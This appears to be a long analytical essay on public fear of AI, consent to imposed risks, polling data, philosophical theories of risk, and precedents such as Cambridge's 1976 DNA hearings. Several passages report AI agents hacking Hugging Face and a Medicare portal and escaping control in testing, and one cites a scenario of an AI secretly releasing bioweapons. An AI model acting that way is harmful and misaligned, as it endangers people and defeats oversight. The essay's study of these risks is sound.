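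Roeser accepts that emotions can be wrong, as eyesight can. People can check their fear against the facts, or by imagining themselves in the place of people the technology would benefit. She also wants engineers to examine their enthusiasm, which is an emotion too. But people who do all this may still disagree. In Masley's example, the Catholic voters' concern for their neighbours' souls and the indignation of the Muslims who want the mosque are both genuine. To decide between them, we need reasons that neither emotion supplies on its own, such as the value of religious freedom. Roeser's argument therefore supports asking frightened people what they have noticed more strongly than it supports trusting their conclusion.

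### The prophecy of doom

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave fear a larger role in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He argued that when a technology has unprecedented power, the "prophecy of doom" deserves "greater heed" than the prophecy of bliss, because nobody can predict the technology's long-term effects and it may be impossible to stop once it has spread. In his view, humanity can survive without great improvements, so nobody has the right to risk everyone's existence for them.

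Jonas called this approach a heuristic of fear, meaning fear that people summon deliberately rather than the kind that keeps them awake. He thought most people feel too little about disasters that would strike people not yet born, so he wanted them to imagine such disasters and let themselves be moved. This fear comes after the forecast, so it can motivate people to take the forecast seriously but can't be evidence that the forecast is right.

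Jonas's rule also has to account for the dangers of giving up a technology. After the accident at Fukushima in 2011, Germany sped up the closure of its nuclear reactors and burned more coal than it otherwise would have. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Jonas could reply that his rule forbids only gambling with the whole of humanity, and that coal smoke, however deadly, doesn't do that. But a single reactor or waste plant doesn't do that either, so on this reading his rule doesn't apply to most of the things people fear.

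AI might threaten the whole of humanity, but so might a future without it. Suppose there is a 4% chance that building advanced AI ends civilisation, and a 1% chance that without it we fail to stop an engineered plague that does the same. Each choice has its own prophecy of doom, so we have to compare the chances. With these numbers, not building AI looks safer, but if the chance of the plague were 6%, building it would look safer. Some people would add Amodei's fear that authoritarian states will build AI first to the risks of not building it. A permanent tyranny would count as a doom for Jonas too, because he wanted a genuinely human life to continue, not just survival.

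The rule is more useful when only one of the two mistakes is permanent. If companies wait ten years and AI turns out to be safe, people will have died of diseases it could have cured, but everyone else can still have the cures. If companies go ahead and AI destroys humanity, nobody can try again. This supports a delay much more than a permanent ban, and it supports a delay only if people use the time to learn about the danger.

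### What numerate people get wrong

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argues that people tend to see danger where the groups they belong to see it. In 2012 he and his colleagues reported on a survey of about 1,500 Americans. People with different cultural values disagreed about how dangerous climate change is, and the disagreement was greater among those who knew more science and were better with numbers.

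Kahan, Slovic and two colleagues then ran an experiment with 1,111 adults. Some saw made-up results from a skin cream trial, in which 223 of the 298 patients who used the cream got better, as did 107 of the 128 who didn't. The improvement rate was lower with the cream (75%) than without it (84%), but the cream seems to work if you compare only the numbers who got better. Other participants saw the same figures presented as data on whether crime had fallen in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns. In some versions the researchers swapped the headings, so that the figures supported the opposite conclusion.

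Numerate people did better on the skin cream problem. On the gun question, they often stopped at the easy wrong answer if it suited their politics and did the division if it didn't. They were about 45 percentage points more likely to be right when the right answer suited their side, compared with about 25 points for less numerate people. Later attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results, particularly on whether numerate people are more biased than others. The original result is still a good reason not to assume that skill with numbers makes someone impartial.

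Experts may be more impartial about the questions they are trained to answer. In a 2016 study, Kahan and colleagues gave 253 judges legal problems that divided the public along cultural lines. The judges mostly agreed about the law, whatever their values, though they were divided about the dangers of climate change and legal marijuana. Similarly, AI researchers may be trustworthy on whether a test can detect deception in a model, but no more reliable than other educated people on whether society will adapt to mass unemployment. Any bias they have may come from loyalty to a company or a movement rather than a political party.

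Partisan loyalty doesn't yet explain most fear of AI. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and concluded that AI was not a polarised issue, although Democrats and Republicans differed in how far they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. Loyalty to one party can't fully explain a fear that both parties share. But people in both parties may have got their fear from the same source, such as a film, and as in the Condorcet calculation, a shared source makes a large number of frightened people less informative than it looks.

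### What Americans fear about AI

Between 24 and 28 September 2026, the AP-NORC Center, a polling group run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation, asked 2,140 adults whether AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and that 8% said too slowly. In a poll of voters about two weeks earlier, half said AI was moving too fast (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*).

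Both polls were about speed, but an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos covered particular dangers. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who saw a "high risk" was 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% for the loss of many jobs, 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, 54% for greater economic inequality, and 33% for human extinction.

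Majorities in both parties worried about hacking, jobs and decision-making. Among Democrats, 66% worried about inequality and 40% about extinction, compared with 36% and 24% of Republicans. Sixty-five percent of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 or over, perhaps because young people have more to lose. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in March, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and that the youngest adults were the most pessimistic.

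The Argument, an online magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI, so over nine-tenths of those who expected extinction considered at least two other issues more important.

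The 27% who answered "likely" and the 33% who answered "high risk" were expressing different beliefs. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% wouldn't call it likely but might reasonably call it a high risk, since most people wouldn't board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing.

Jain's figures don't fit well with the simplest sceptical view, that people exaggerate any terrible outcome. Many people seem to accept that extinction is likely without treating it as urgent. But the figures fit the idea that fear depends on what people can picture. Third Way's *Proceed with Caution* describes voters as most worried about threats to their families, finances and personal information, and less worried about the pace of AI development. Data centres are easy to picture too. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports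 that 61% of 1,320 adults surveyed between 16 June and 19 July opposed new ones in their area, up 12 points from February and March, although broader views of AI had hardly changed. A government that measured danger by public alarm would therefore worry more about data centres than about extinction, even if the 27% were right.

Third Way also concludes that people who are more familiar with AI fear it less but want regulation just as much. If so, reassuring the public wouldn't end the demand for rules. Some of that demand comes from distrust of the companies. In May, CBS News (2026) asked whether "AI companies and developers are trying to encourage AI's use" for various purposes. 71% said yes for scientific and medical advances, 78% for replacing human workers, and 78% for giving themselves more power. Even a safety test that shows a model is harmless may reveal nothing about its maker's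 motives.

People who want limits mostly don't want a ban. In September, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Austin reports that in the Wall Street Journal poll, 63% favoured a pause to put safeguards in place and 57% favoured immediate federal regulation. It is odd that the pause was more popular, because a compulsory pause would itself be a very strict regulation. People may have liked the promise of safeguards, or disliked the word "federal". Austin doesn't give the exact questions, so the percentages are only a rough guide to what people would accept.

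### The same questions for experts

In 2024 the Pew Research Center put many of the same questions to 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts in the United States. The survey found that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Among the public, 64% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, as did 39% of the experts. But nearly six in ten people in each group worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would go too far.

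The experts' optimism may come from knowing more about AI. It may also come from their own prospects, since 76% of them expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. Male and female experts also disagreed, with 63% of the men but only 36% of the women expecting AI to have a positive effect on the country. Few AI experts have studied labour markets, so their confidence about jobs deserves less weight than their confidence about technical questions.

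AI researchers do worry about some risks. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander cites another 2024 survey, by Katja Grace and colleagues, of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Over half of them put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, at 10% or more. Alexander notes that most were academics with no company affiliation, so a plot to raise share prices can't explain their answers. But such estimates are fragile, since the median answer in the previous year's survey was 5% or 10% depending on how Grace's team worded the question.

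### Pinker, Lind and Alexander

In September 2026 Alexander challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about whether AI might destroy humanity. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) because he thinks such debates reward clever insults more than truth. He stood by his view that most of the disaster scenarios are "preposterous", including one in which an AI turns our bodies into paperclips.

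Pinker argues that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can keep rising until a machine knows everything. He says any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word. He says GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just short of human ability. He adds that the models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts.

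Alexander also reviews Pinker's record. In 2023 Pinker noted that chatbots couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that the technology would "improve exponentially". Since then, an unreleased OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move. Alexander is clearly right about the trend. Pinker is still right that a very intelligent machine would need experiments to learn some things, but that might only mean it takes longer to become dangerous.

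To cause extinction, however, a superintelligent machine would also need aims that conflicted with ours and the means to kill us, and we would have to fail to stop it. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), Pinker quotes a scenario that Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI secretly releases biological weapons in mid-2030 and drones kill the survivors. Details like these make a story more frightening and less probable. If a story has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole story has a 17% chance. But AI could destroy humanity in other ways, so the overall chance that it does is higher than the chance of any one story.

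Alexander has put the chance of extinction at between one in five and one in three. Pinker dismisses such figures as "moods with decimal points", and Robbins (2026) awards him a point for the phrase in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. But if nobody can calculate the chance, Pinker can't calculate that it is close to zero. Robbins notes that the two men agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. Their disagreement matters most for how much we should give up to be safe. A ten-year delay might be well worthwhile if it removed a 25% chance of extinction, but not if it removed a one-in-a-billion chance.

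Lind (2026) argues in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with the dangers of AI. He thinks Trump and Lina Khan, who enforced competition law under President Biden, share this view. But Khan wrote that any new efforts should go "alongside enforcing existing laws", which leaves more room for new rules than Lind suggests. Lind also argues that there is no "one" AI, only tools with different uses in medicine, defence and other fields, each of which needs its own rules. This makes sense for a tutoring program and a missile system, but less so for a frontier model, which thousands of businesses may use for different purposes and which may do damage before anyone has found a use for it, as happened when agents still in a test attacked Hugging Face.

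"Panic" is also an odd description of a public in which only 6% of voters call AI a top issue. Covid killed millions of people, so there was something to fear even if governments overreacted to it.

### Which fears the incidents support

AI agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face, which strongly supports the most common fear, that AI will hack secure systems. In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) discusses another case, in which an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. He thinks it shows that the real danger is mundane, and that the AI companies make it worse by fixating on a "machine god".

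The incidents also lend some support to the fear that companies will lose control of their systems. According to California's complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face from the victim, so at least one leading company couldn't always tell what its agents were doing.

The break-ins are much weaker evidence about extinction. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is on course to escape human control permanently. Suppose also that a break-in like these was 90% likely by now if AI is on that course, and 60% likely even if it isn't, because of ordinary carelessness. After hearing of the break-in, that person should raise the 10% to about 14%. Korman is right that the break-ins have a mundane explanation, but that doesn't rule out the possibility that AI is on course to escape control.

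Break-ins are no evidence about harms to jobs, equality or people's ability to think for themselves. Those harms might build up for years without any incident. If companies replace junior staff by not hiring new ones, nobody is dismissed and there is no victim to report the harm. Finding out whether the fear about jobs is justified will require looking at hiring figures.

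## Whether imposing a risk requires consent

Hiring figures may show how likely people are to lose their jobs to AI, but not whether anyone has the right to expose them to that risk. Slovic found that people particularly dread hazards they didn't choose, and they may mind most that somebody else put them in danger without asking. If so, their fear matters mainly because it draws attention to the lack of consent, and someone who isn't afraid but didn't consent either has the same complaint.

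Consent can change what kind of act someone performs. The philosopher Douglas MacLean (2012) points out in *Informed Consent and the Construction of Values* that consent separates life-saving surgery from assault with a deadly weapon.

### Jumping the bridge

Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes about human extinction, argues in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* that AI companies committed a form of tyranny by releasing AI "without our permission or consent" while predicting that it might destroy the world. Torres imagines the head of a fertiliser company in Toronto announcing that a new compound might explode and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would rush to stop the company, Torres says, yet AI executives warn of worse outcomes from their own products and carry on.

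Torres overstates one of the forecasts by presenting Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go very badly as the chance that AI kills everyone. But the argument would work with a far lower figure. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a family in a taxi approaching a drawbridge that has begun to rise. The driver asks whether to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Almost anyone would refuse, and the family is given a choice that AI developers have not given the public.

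Torres makes the same charge about chatbots in general and about the many low-quality AI-generated videos online. The charge is much weaker in these cases, because people don't need the public's permission to publish something bad, such as a poor magazine. The demand for consent is most plausible when people's lives are at stake.

### A town full of vetoes

Dangers to life are also very common. Anyone who drives to work slightly raises the chance that each pedestrian in town will die that day. If driving required everyone's consent, each driver in a town of 10,000 would need 9,999 permissions, and a single refusal would prevent the trip. A pilot would need permission from every household under the flight path. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), describes the result as a "society of stalemates", in which neighbours can veto each other's cars and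 coal fires. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem.

The problem gets worse when we consider long-term effects. A trip to the shops delays other drivers, which may change when couples conceive and so which children are born, and one of those children may grow up to kill someone. In *The paralysis argument*, Mogensen and MacAskill (2021) conclude that, given such remote effects, the usual moral rules against doing harm imply that we should try to do as little as possible, which they consider absurd.

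One response is to require consent only for risks above some threshold, such as one in a million. But Nozick, who raised the problem in 1974, saw no basis for a threshold in a theory of rights, since a thief who takes only a penny still violates the owner's rights. A threshold for each act also doesn't limit the total risk. If a thousand factories each expose a town to a risk just under one in a million, together they expose it to a risk of nearly one in a thousand.

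In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, Smith (2024) suggests asking how abnormal the circumstances would have to be for a harm to happen, as well as how probable the harm is. If a careful driver kills a pedestrian, something unusual must have gone wrong, such as a sudden brake failure. If a man fires blindly into a wood and hits a walker, nothing unusual has happened, even if the harm was just as improbable. This would explain why the shooter wrongs the walker, while the driver may not wrong anyone. OpenAI has lost control of its agents so often in testing that another escape would hardly be abnormal, though an escape that killed everyone would still be very abnormal.

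### Agreement at second hand

A government making a decision for millions of people can't get consent from each of them. In *Risk and Consent*, MacLean (1982) still thought consent was the most promising way to justify such decisions, and he described three indirect models of it. He thought the models that could justify more were also more controversial.

A miner who accepts extra pay for working underground has come close to consenting to the danger, but his contract doesn't cover the people who live beside the mine. An elected government can claim to have consented for them, although some of them voted for the other party. An official who argues that any reasonable person would accept the mine's dust can justify almost anything, including exposing people who have told her they refuse.

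AI companies have a particular reason to avoid that last argument. It lets a company that is confident reasonable people would accept the risk go ahead without asking actual people, and the company's confidence is part of what worries them.

### Hansson's exchange of risks

Other philosophers keep the right against risk but allow other people to override it. Hansson, for example, thinks everyone has a right not to have others put their health or property at risk, and asks when others may override that right. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines this strategy and one other.

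The requirement of consent can't be waived whenever the total benefits are greater than the total risks. A polluting factory could then operate without its neighbours' consent because it made the whole country slightly richer, even though they breathed all the fumes. But if consent could be waived only when a risk benefited the person exposed to it, traffic would stop, because most cars are of no use to any particular pedestrian.

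Hansson's answer is that people can exchange risks to their mutual benefit. I may drive near you because you may drive near me, and we are both better off. People can also exchange different risks. Someone who lives beside a paint factory and never buys paint may buy medicines from a factory that pollutes another town, where people do buy paint. But a society could give one class all the dangerous jobs and leave its members only slightly better off than if they lived outside society. Hansson therefore requires the whole system of risks to be fair as well as to benefit each person in it.

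On Hansson's view, a company may expose someone to a risk she has refused, as long as the system treats her fairly. This keeps one person's refusal from blocking an activity, but someone has to judge whether the system is fair. If the company does, she has to take its word, so Hansson's test works best when a public body she can help control makes that judgment.

### Jeb's arm

Contractualists, who follow the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, ask whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle that permits an act. People may object only on their own behalf, and the person with the largest complaint usually wins. On this view, we may not kill one man to spare ten million people a slight discomfort, because we may not add up their small complaints.

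Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, explains how risk divides contractualists. In one example, Jeb is an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and never flies. He and ten million people like him each face a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of serious injury from plane debris. Before anything falls, each can complain only about a tiny risk, which matters less than what travellers would lose if nobody could fly. Contractualists who judge the risk at this point (the ex ante view) allow air travel. But about ten of these people will probably be injured, and if debris takes off Jeb's arm, his complaint is greater than any traveller's. Contractualists who judge after the injury (the ex post view) therefore seem to have to ban flying. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* nevertheless defends the ex post view, because the ex ante view has implications that most contractualists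 would find very hard to accept.

Endörfer thinks the airlines may fly if they properly compensate Jeb for the loss of his arm. Endörfer argues that the ex ante view can't justify full compensation, because it counts only the complaint Jeb had before the accident. If an arm is worth $1 million and Jeb had a one-in-a-million chance of losing his, that complaint would justify paying him only $1.

Compensation also requires someone to identify the victims. In one of Hansson's examples, 1,000 people breathe a chemical that raises their chance of leukaemia from 1% to 1.5%. About 15 fall ill, but 10 would have done so anyway, and doctors cannot tell which cases the chemical caused.

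### Eight million expected deaths

Suppose a company wants to release an AI system that has a 0.1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. The risk to each person is small. About 170,000 people die every day, so the average person already faces roughly the same chance of dying in any seven weeks. But the expected number of deaths is 8 million.

In the same argument about particle colliders, one group of physicists calculated that the chance of a collider destroying the Earth was below two in 100 million, and called this a safe limit. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) replied that this limit still allowed up to 120 expected deaths. He calculated that matching official policy on radiation would require a risk of no more than about one in a million billion per year, even if future lives counted for nothing. A 0.1% risk in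 one year is a trillion times larger than that limit.

Under a rule of individual consent, one person anywhere on earth could stop the release by refusing. Someone who minimises expected deaths would allow it only if it saved more than 8 million lives. Hansson doubts that expected deaths are a good guide here. They work for road safety because there are so many accidents that the actual number of deaths stays close to the average, but extinction can happen only once. The release has a 99.9% chance of killing nobody and a 0.1% chance of killing everybody. If companies took about 700 independent risks of this size, humanity would have about a 50% chance of surviving.

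On Hansson's own test, the result depends on how the benefits are distributed. If the system lowered everyone's chance of dying of disease by five percentage points, a farmer in a poor country would have good reason to accept the 0.1% risk. If it lowered her chance by only 0.2 points but lowered the chance for people in rich countries by 30, she would still gain overall, but she could fairly object to her share of the benefit.

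Ex ante contractualism seems to let the company risk the whole of humanity for one person. Suppose the system has a 30% chance of curing one dying patient and is useless to everyone else. The patient loses a 30% chance of life if the company holds it back, while everyone else faces only a 0.1% chance of death if the company releases it. Ex ante contractualism compares these complaints one at a time and doesn't allow adding up the 8 billion smaller ones, so the patient's complaint prevails.

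The ex post view may not forbid this, because the AI system will probably kill nobody, and Endörfer notes that the view may allow people to discount a harm when they can't foresee that anyone will suffer it. The view would forbid a poison that gave each person a separate 0.1% chance of dying, because about 8 million people would almost certainly die. It could therefore be stricter about falling debris than about extinction. Contractualists could avoid this result by considering the number of complaints when all of them are about death, but they would have to give up part of the rule against adding complaints together.

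Compensation doesn't help either, because extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive it. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes that it is wrong to risk more harm than anyone could realistically repair. That limit would rule out risking everyone's lives much more readily than risking damage to their windows.

### Russian roulette or risky surgery

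In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligent AI to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. If AI could prevent every death, it would save 8 million lives in 47 days at the current death rate.

Bostrom first supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that successful AI would let them live another 1,400 by keeping their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97%. He doesn't recommend accepting a risk that large. He admits that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die at once, and his later models often favour moving quickly and then pausing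 briefly before full release.

In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, which compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery, a reader objects that the comparison leaves out the patient's own preferences. People may care more about their children, or about the world not ending, than about living for centuries. A surgeon who operates on someone who has refused can't justify the operation by showing that it raised her life expectancy.

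Humanity also differs from a single patient because its members stand to gain different amounts from the same risk. Suppose AI would add only 20 years to each life. By the same arithmetic, an 80-year-old with 8 years left gains on average if the risk of death is below 71%, but a 20-year-old with 60 years left gains only if it is below 25%. Bostrom recognises this conflict and says the old, the sick and the poor have most reason to want AI soon. Torres expects a small elite to keep the benefits, in which case the poor would take the risk and get little for it. Even people with identical prospects may disagree, because some are more cautious than others. Scharding (2021), in *Contractualism and risk preferences*, argues that some people could therefore reasonably reject the limits on risk that other contractualists propose.

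### How could the world agree?

Using a chatbot isn't consent to a risk of extinction. An elected government has a better claim to accept risks for its citizens, as governments do when they license nuclear reactors. Voters can replace it if they think it accepts too much risk. But an American government has no authority to accept a risk for people in Kenya.

A treaty could include Kenya's government. But if every government had to approve, any one of them could block the system, repeating the stalemate in Hansson's town on a larger scale. Many governments also never asked their own people for consent. International law might protect those people anyway. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have an obligation to regulate AI, starting from the right to life, which forbids arbitrary killing. The same right can also support the use of AI, since UNESCO has encouraged states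 to use AI to improve health and protect life.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström would ask the public directly. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent.

A majority is much easier to get than unanimity, but it isn't quite consent. If two of the three passengers in the taxi vote to jump the bridge, the third still hasn't agreed. The driver could stop and let her out, but nobody can leave the planet, and people may also die if AI isn't built. A global referendum is therefore better understood as a fair way to decide when people can't all have a veto, because even the losing side's votes count equally.

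Torres recalls that Sam Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that OpenAI was planning something similar, a way for people across much of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board. OpenAI never did this. Torres calls the promise a lie, though the company may have planned it and later dropped the idea.

### People nobody can ask

About a quarter of people are under 15, and any referendum would exclude most of them. Their parents can consent for them within limits. A mother may agree to a dangerous operation that could save her child, but not to a dangerous experiment on the child that could benefit only herself.

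The same limit seems right for people who don't exist yet. Living people can't accept a risk of extinction on behalf of later generations just because they themselves might live for centuries. They would have a better case if AI also protected later generations from something like an engineered plague. Bostrom thinks it could, but his calculations cover only people alive today, and he leaves future generations to later work.

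Contractualism has trouble with future people too. If AI kills everyone in 2035, the people who would have been born in 2100 will never exist, so it's hard to say who has a complaint about the loss of their lives. If AI instead helps a tyranny last for centuries, millions of people will live under it and can object. It would be odd to conclude that extinction is the lesser worry. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) suggests that the worst part of a disaster that destroyed the Earth may be the loss of all future generations, rather than the deaths of everyone then alive, and we can believe this without identifying a victim.

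*The societal disruption of artificial intelligence*, an opinion article in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, argues that in a democracy, voters rather than "a room of computer scientists" should make decisions that may irreversibly harm later generations. Today's voters may also neglect those generations, so a legislature might appoint someone to argue for future people's interests. The safest choice for later generations is often one they could reverse.

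### Danger, reasonable belief and fear

If a man points a gun that he believes may be loaded at a stranger and pulls the trigger, he wrongs her even if the chamber is empty. She was in no actual danger, but he had no right to take what he believed was a risk of shooting her. Her complaint doesn't depend on fear either, since she would have it even if she had been asleep.

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues instead that complaints depend on the objective risk, not on what the evidence suggests. This view has some appeal when a company hides a danger. If the company's tests show that a model is likely to escape while everyone outside thinks it is safe, the public still has a complaint. But we can explain that complaint by what the company knew, or would have known if it had looked. Objective risk is also hard to use in advance. If a finished model will certainly escape, the objective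 risk may be 100% even though every competent tester has put it at 0.1%.

People's claim to a say in a risk therefore depends mainly on what people could reasonably believe, given the evidence that the person imposing the risk has or ought to have. Someone with good evidence of danger has this claim even if the danger does not frighten her. If someone is afraid only because of a film, it would be decent to explain why he is mistaken, but his fear does not give him a claim to a say.

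### When experts disagree about the odds

Reasonable people with the same evidence may still estimate a risk very differently. A 0.001% chance that an AI system kills everyone means 80,000 expected deaths, and a 10% chance means 800 million. Suppose an official is 90% confident in the lower probability and 10% confident in the higher one. Her overall estimate is about 1%, or 80 million expected deaths, nearly all of them due to the higher probability. She therefore can't just adopt the majority view among experts and ignore the rest. But the pessimists have to give her reasons, since she shouldn't raise her estimate merely because someone asserts a higher number.

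Agreement among experts doesn't remove the problem, because they may all be wrong. *Probing the Improbable* points out that a safety calculation gives the chance of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose a company's analysis puts the risk at one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the analysis is badly flawed, and the risk in that case is 5%, the overall risk is about 0.05%, or 500 times the company's figure. Hansson thinks non-experts may reasonably see the experts' fallibility as a large part of the danger. He gives the example of someone who checks a revolver and says he knows it is empty, but still refuses to let anyone point it at his head and pull the trigger.

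The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been more than three in a million. Kent could find no calculation behind that number. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought that Compton had made it up and that the true chance was far smaller. Even if the number had been right, Compton would still have chosen the limit for everyone.

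Kent wants people to agree on how much risk is acceptable before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and wants experts with no stake in the experiment to join the debate. For AI, a legislature could set the limit and require companies to show their evidence to independent testers before training or releasing a model. If the testers still disagreed, they would have to publish the range of their estimates and explain why they differ. The legislature needn't wait for proof of danger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the precautionary principle in European law allows governments to act on reasonable scientific suspicion.

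## What happened when worried publics were given a say

Governments that act on a suspicion of danger are often responding to frightened voters. Thierer and other defenders of permissionless innovation expect such voters to block useful technology if they get the chance. Fiorino's arguments imply that involving the public will produce better decisions, or at least ones that people accept more readily. Both predictions are hard to test, because governments and companies often ask worried people for their views but seldom promise to act on them. We learn little from a technology going ahead after a public debate if the public couldn't have stopped it, and a technology that fails after a debate may have been failing already.

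### Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976

In 1976 Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genetic material from different organisms. Some biologists feared that altered bacteria would escape and cause disease. The laboratory was planned for one of the most densely populated cities in the United States, with P3 containment, the second strictest of four levels. The city's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had fought Harvard for years and once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking (Scheffler 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*), called public hearings. In July the city council voted 5–4 to halt the riskier experiments for three months (Science for the People, *Current Opinion*), and it later extended the halt by another three (*The Harvard Crimson*, "Testing 'God's Law'").

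The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. He chose residents with no stake in the research, including a nurse, a structural engineer, a nun who worked for a hospital board and a businessman who had once been mayor. In his letter to the council, City of Cambridge (1976), Sullivan explained that he had decided against mixing supporters and opponents with neutral citizens because he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also decided against appointing scientists because he thought he would struggle to find any who hadn't already made up their minds.

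The board could hire consultants and ask Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for their laboratory plans, but it could only advise. It met for more than four months and heard 75 hours of testimony, according to *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977). Its original chairman, who was also the city's acting health commissioner, gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest.

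In January 1977 the board recommended allowing P3 research under stricter rules than those of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of it. Laboratories would have to check whether organisms were escaping, and a new city committee would oversee them. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci proposed a complete ban instead and lost. He then joined the other eight councillors in voting for the board's proposals, but filed an affidavit stating how much he disliked them.

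Fear therefore delayed the research but didn't stop it, even though the council had the legal power to ban it. The delay and the new rules did hinder scientists. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that the city forbade work the NIH allowed. Harvard biologists had to borrow bench space elsewhere until their own laboratory was ready, and one of them, Walter Gilbert, took his gene-cloning experiments to a biological warfare laboratory in England.

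It is harder to judge whether the board decided better than scientists would have. Sheldon Krimsky, one of its members, thought scientists' assurances rested on analogies and very little data. The board asked for a national register of laboratory workers so that researchers could look for illnesses that took years to appear. No epidemic followed, and the NIH later relaxed its own rules, so the extra precautions probably prevented little harm. But nobody knew that in 1977, and it was reasonable to accept some burden to find out.

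The rules didn't drive the industry away. In 1980 the biotechnology company Biogen was looking for an American site. Internal documents quoted by Scheffler show that it favoured Cambridge partly because the city had already debated DNA research, while nobody knew what the neighbouring towns would do. Cambridge had accidentally repealed its DNA rules in 1978, and Biogen helped to revive them. The company was willing to accept inspections and health monitoring in return for a permit that the city wouldn't reopen every year. By 2024 ninety communities in the Boston area had similar rules, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world.

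Scheffler argues that stable local rules helped the industry, because banks would not lend for a laboratory that angry neighbours might close. That is plausible, but Biogen's documents show that it also insisted on a site near Harvard or MIT, and Californian companies grew quickly under looser rules. Cambridge is good evidence that an industry can thrive under strict rules, but weaker evidence that the rules cause it to thrive.

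The evidence on acceptance is also mixed. The Harvard Crimson reported that both George Wald, who had opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who chaired the biochemistry department, praised the board. But when Biogen arrived, a former board member told a hearing that she and her neighbours were "very, very frightened". Nobody came to object when the company applied to expand in 1982, but by then it was promising jobs and taxes to a city that had lost many of its factories. Vellucci himself told the head of another biotechnology company that he would "roast" him in public but wanted him in Cambridge.

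That company, the Genetics Institute, had first tried neighbouring Somerville, which had never held a debate of this kind. About 200 residents came to a meeting, and the aldermen wouldn't issue a permit. Fear kept the laboratory out of Somerville, but the company opened in Boston and then moved to Cambridge.

### GM Nation?

In 2003 the British government had to decide whether farmers could grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. It paid for a public debate called GM Nation?, alongside a review of the science and a study of costs and benefits. The debate had a budget of £500,000 and lasted a few weeks that summer. Anyone could attend one of several hundred meetings or fill in a form, and about 37,000 forms came back, according to the Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*. The organisers also recruited 77 people who had taken little interest in the subject and divided them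 into ten small groups, which each met twice, two weeks apart.

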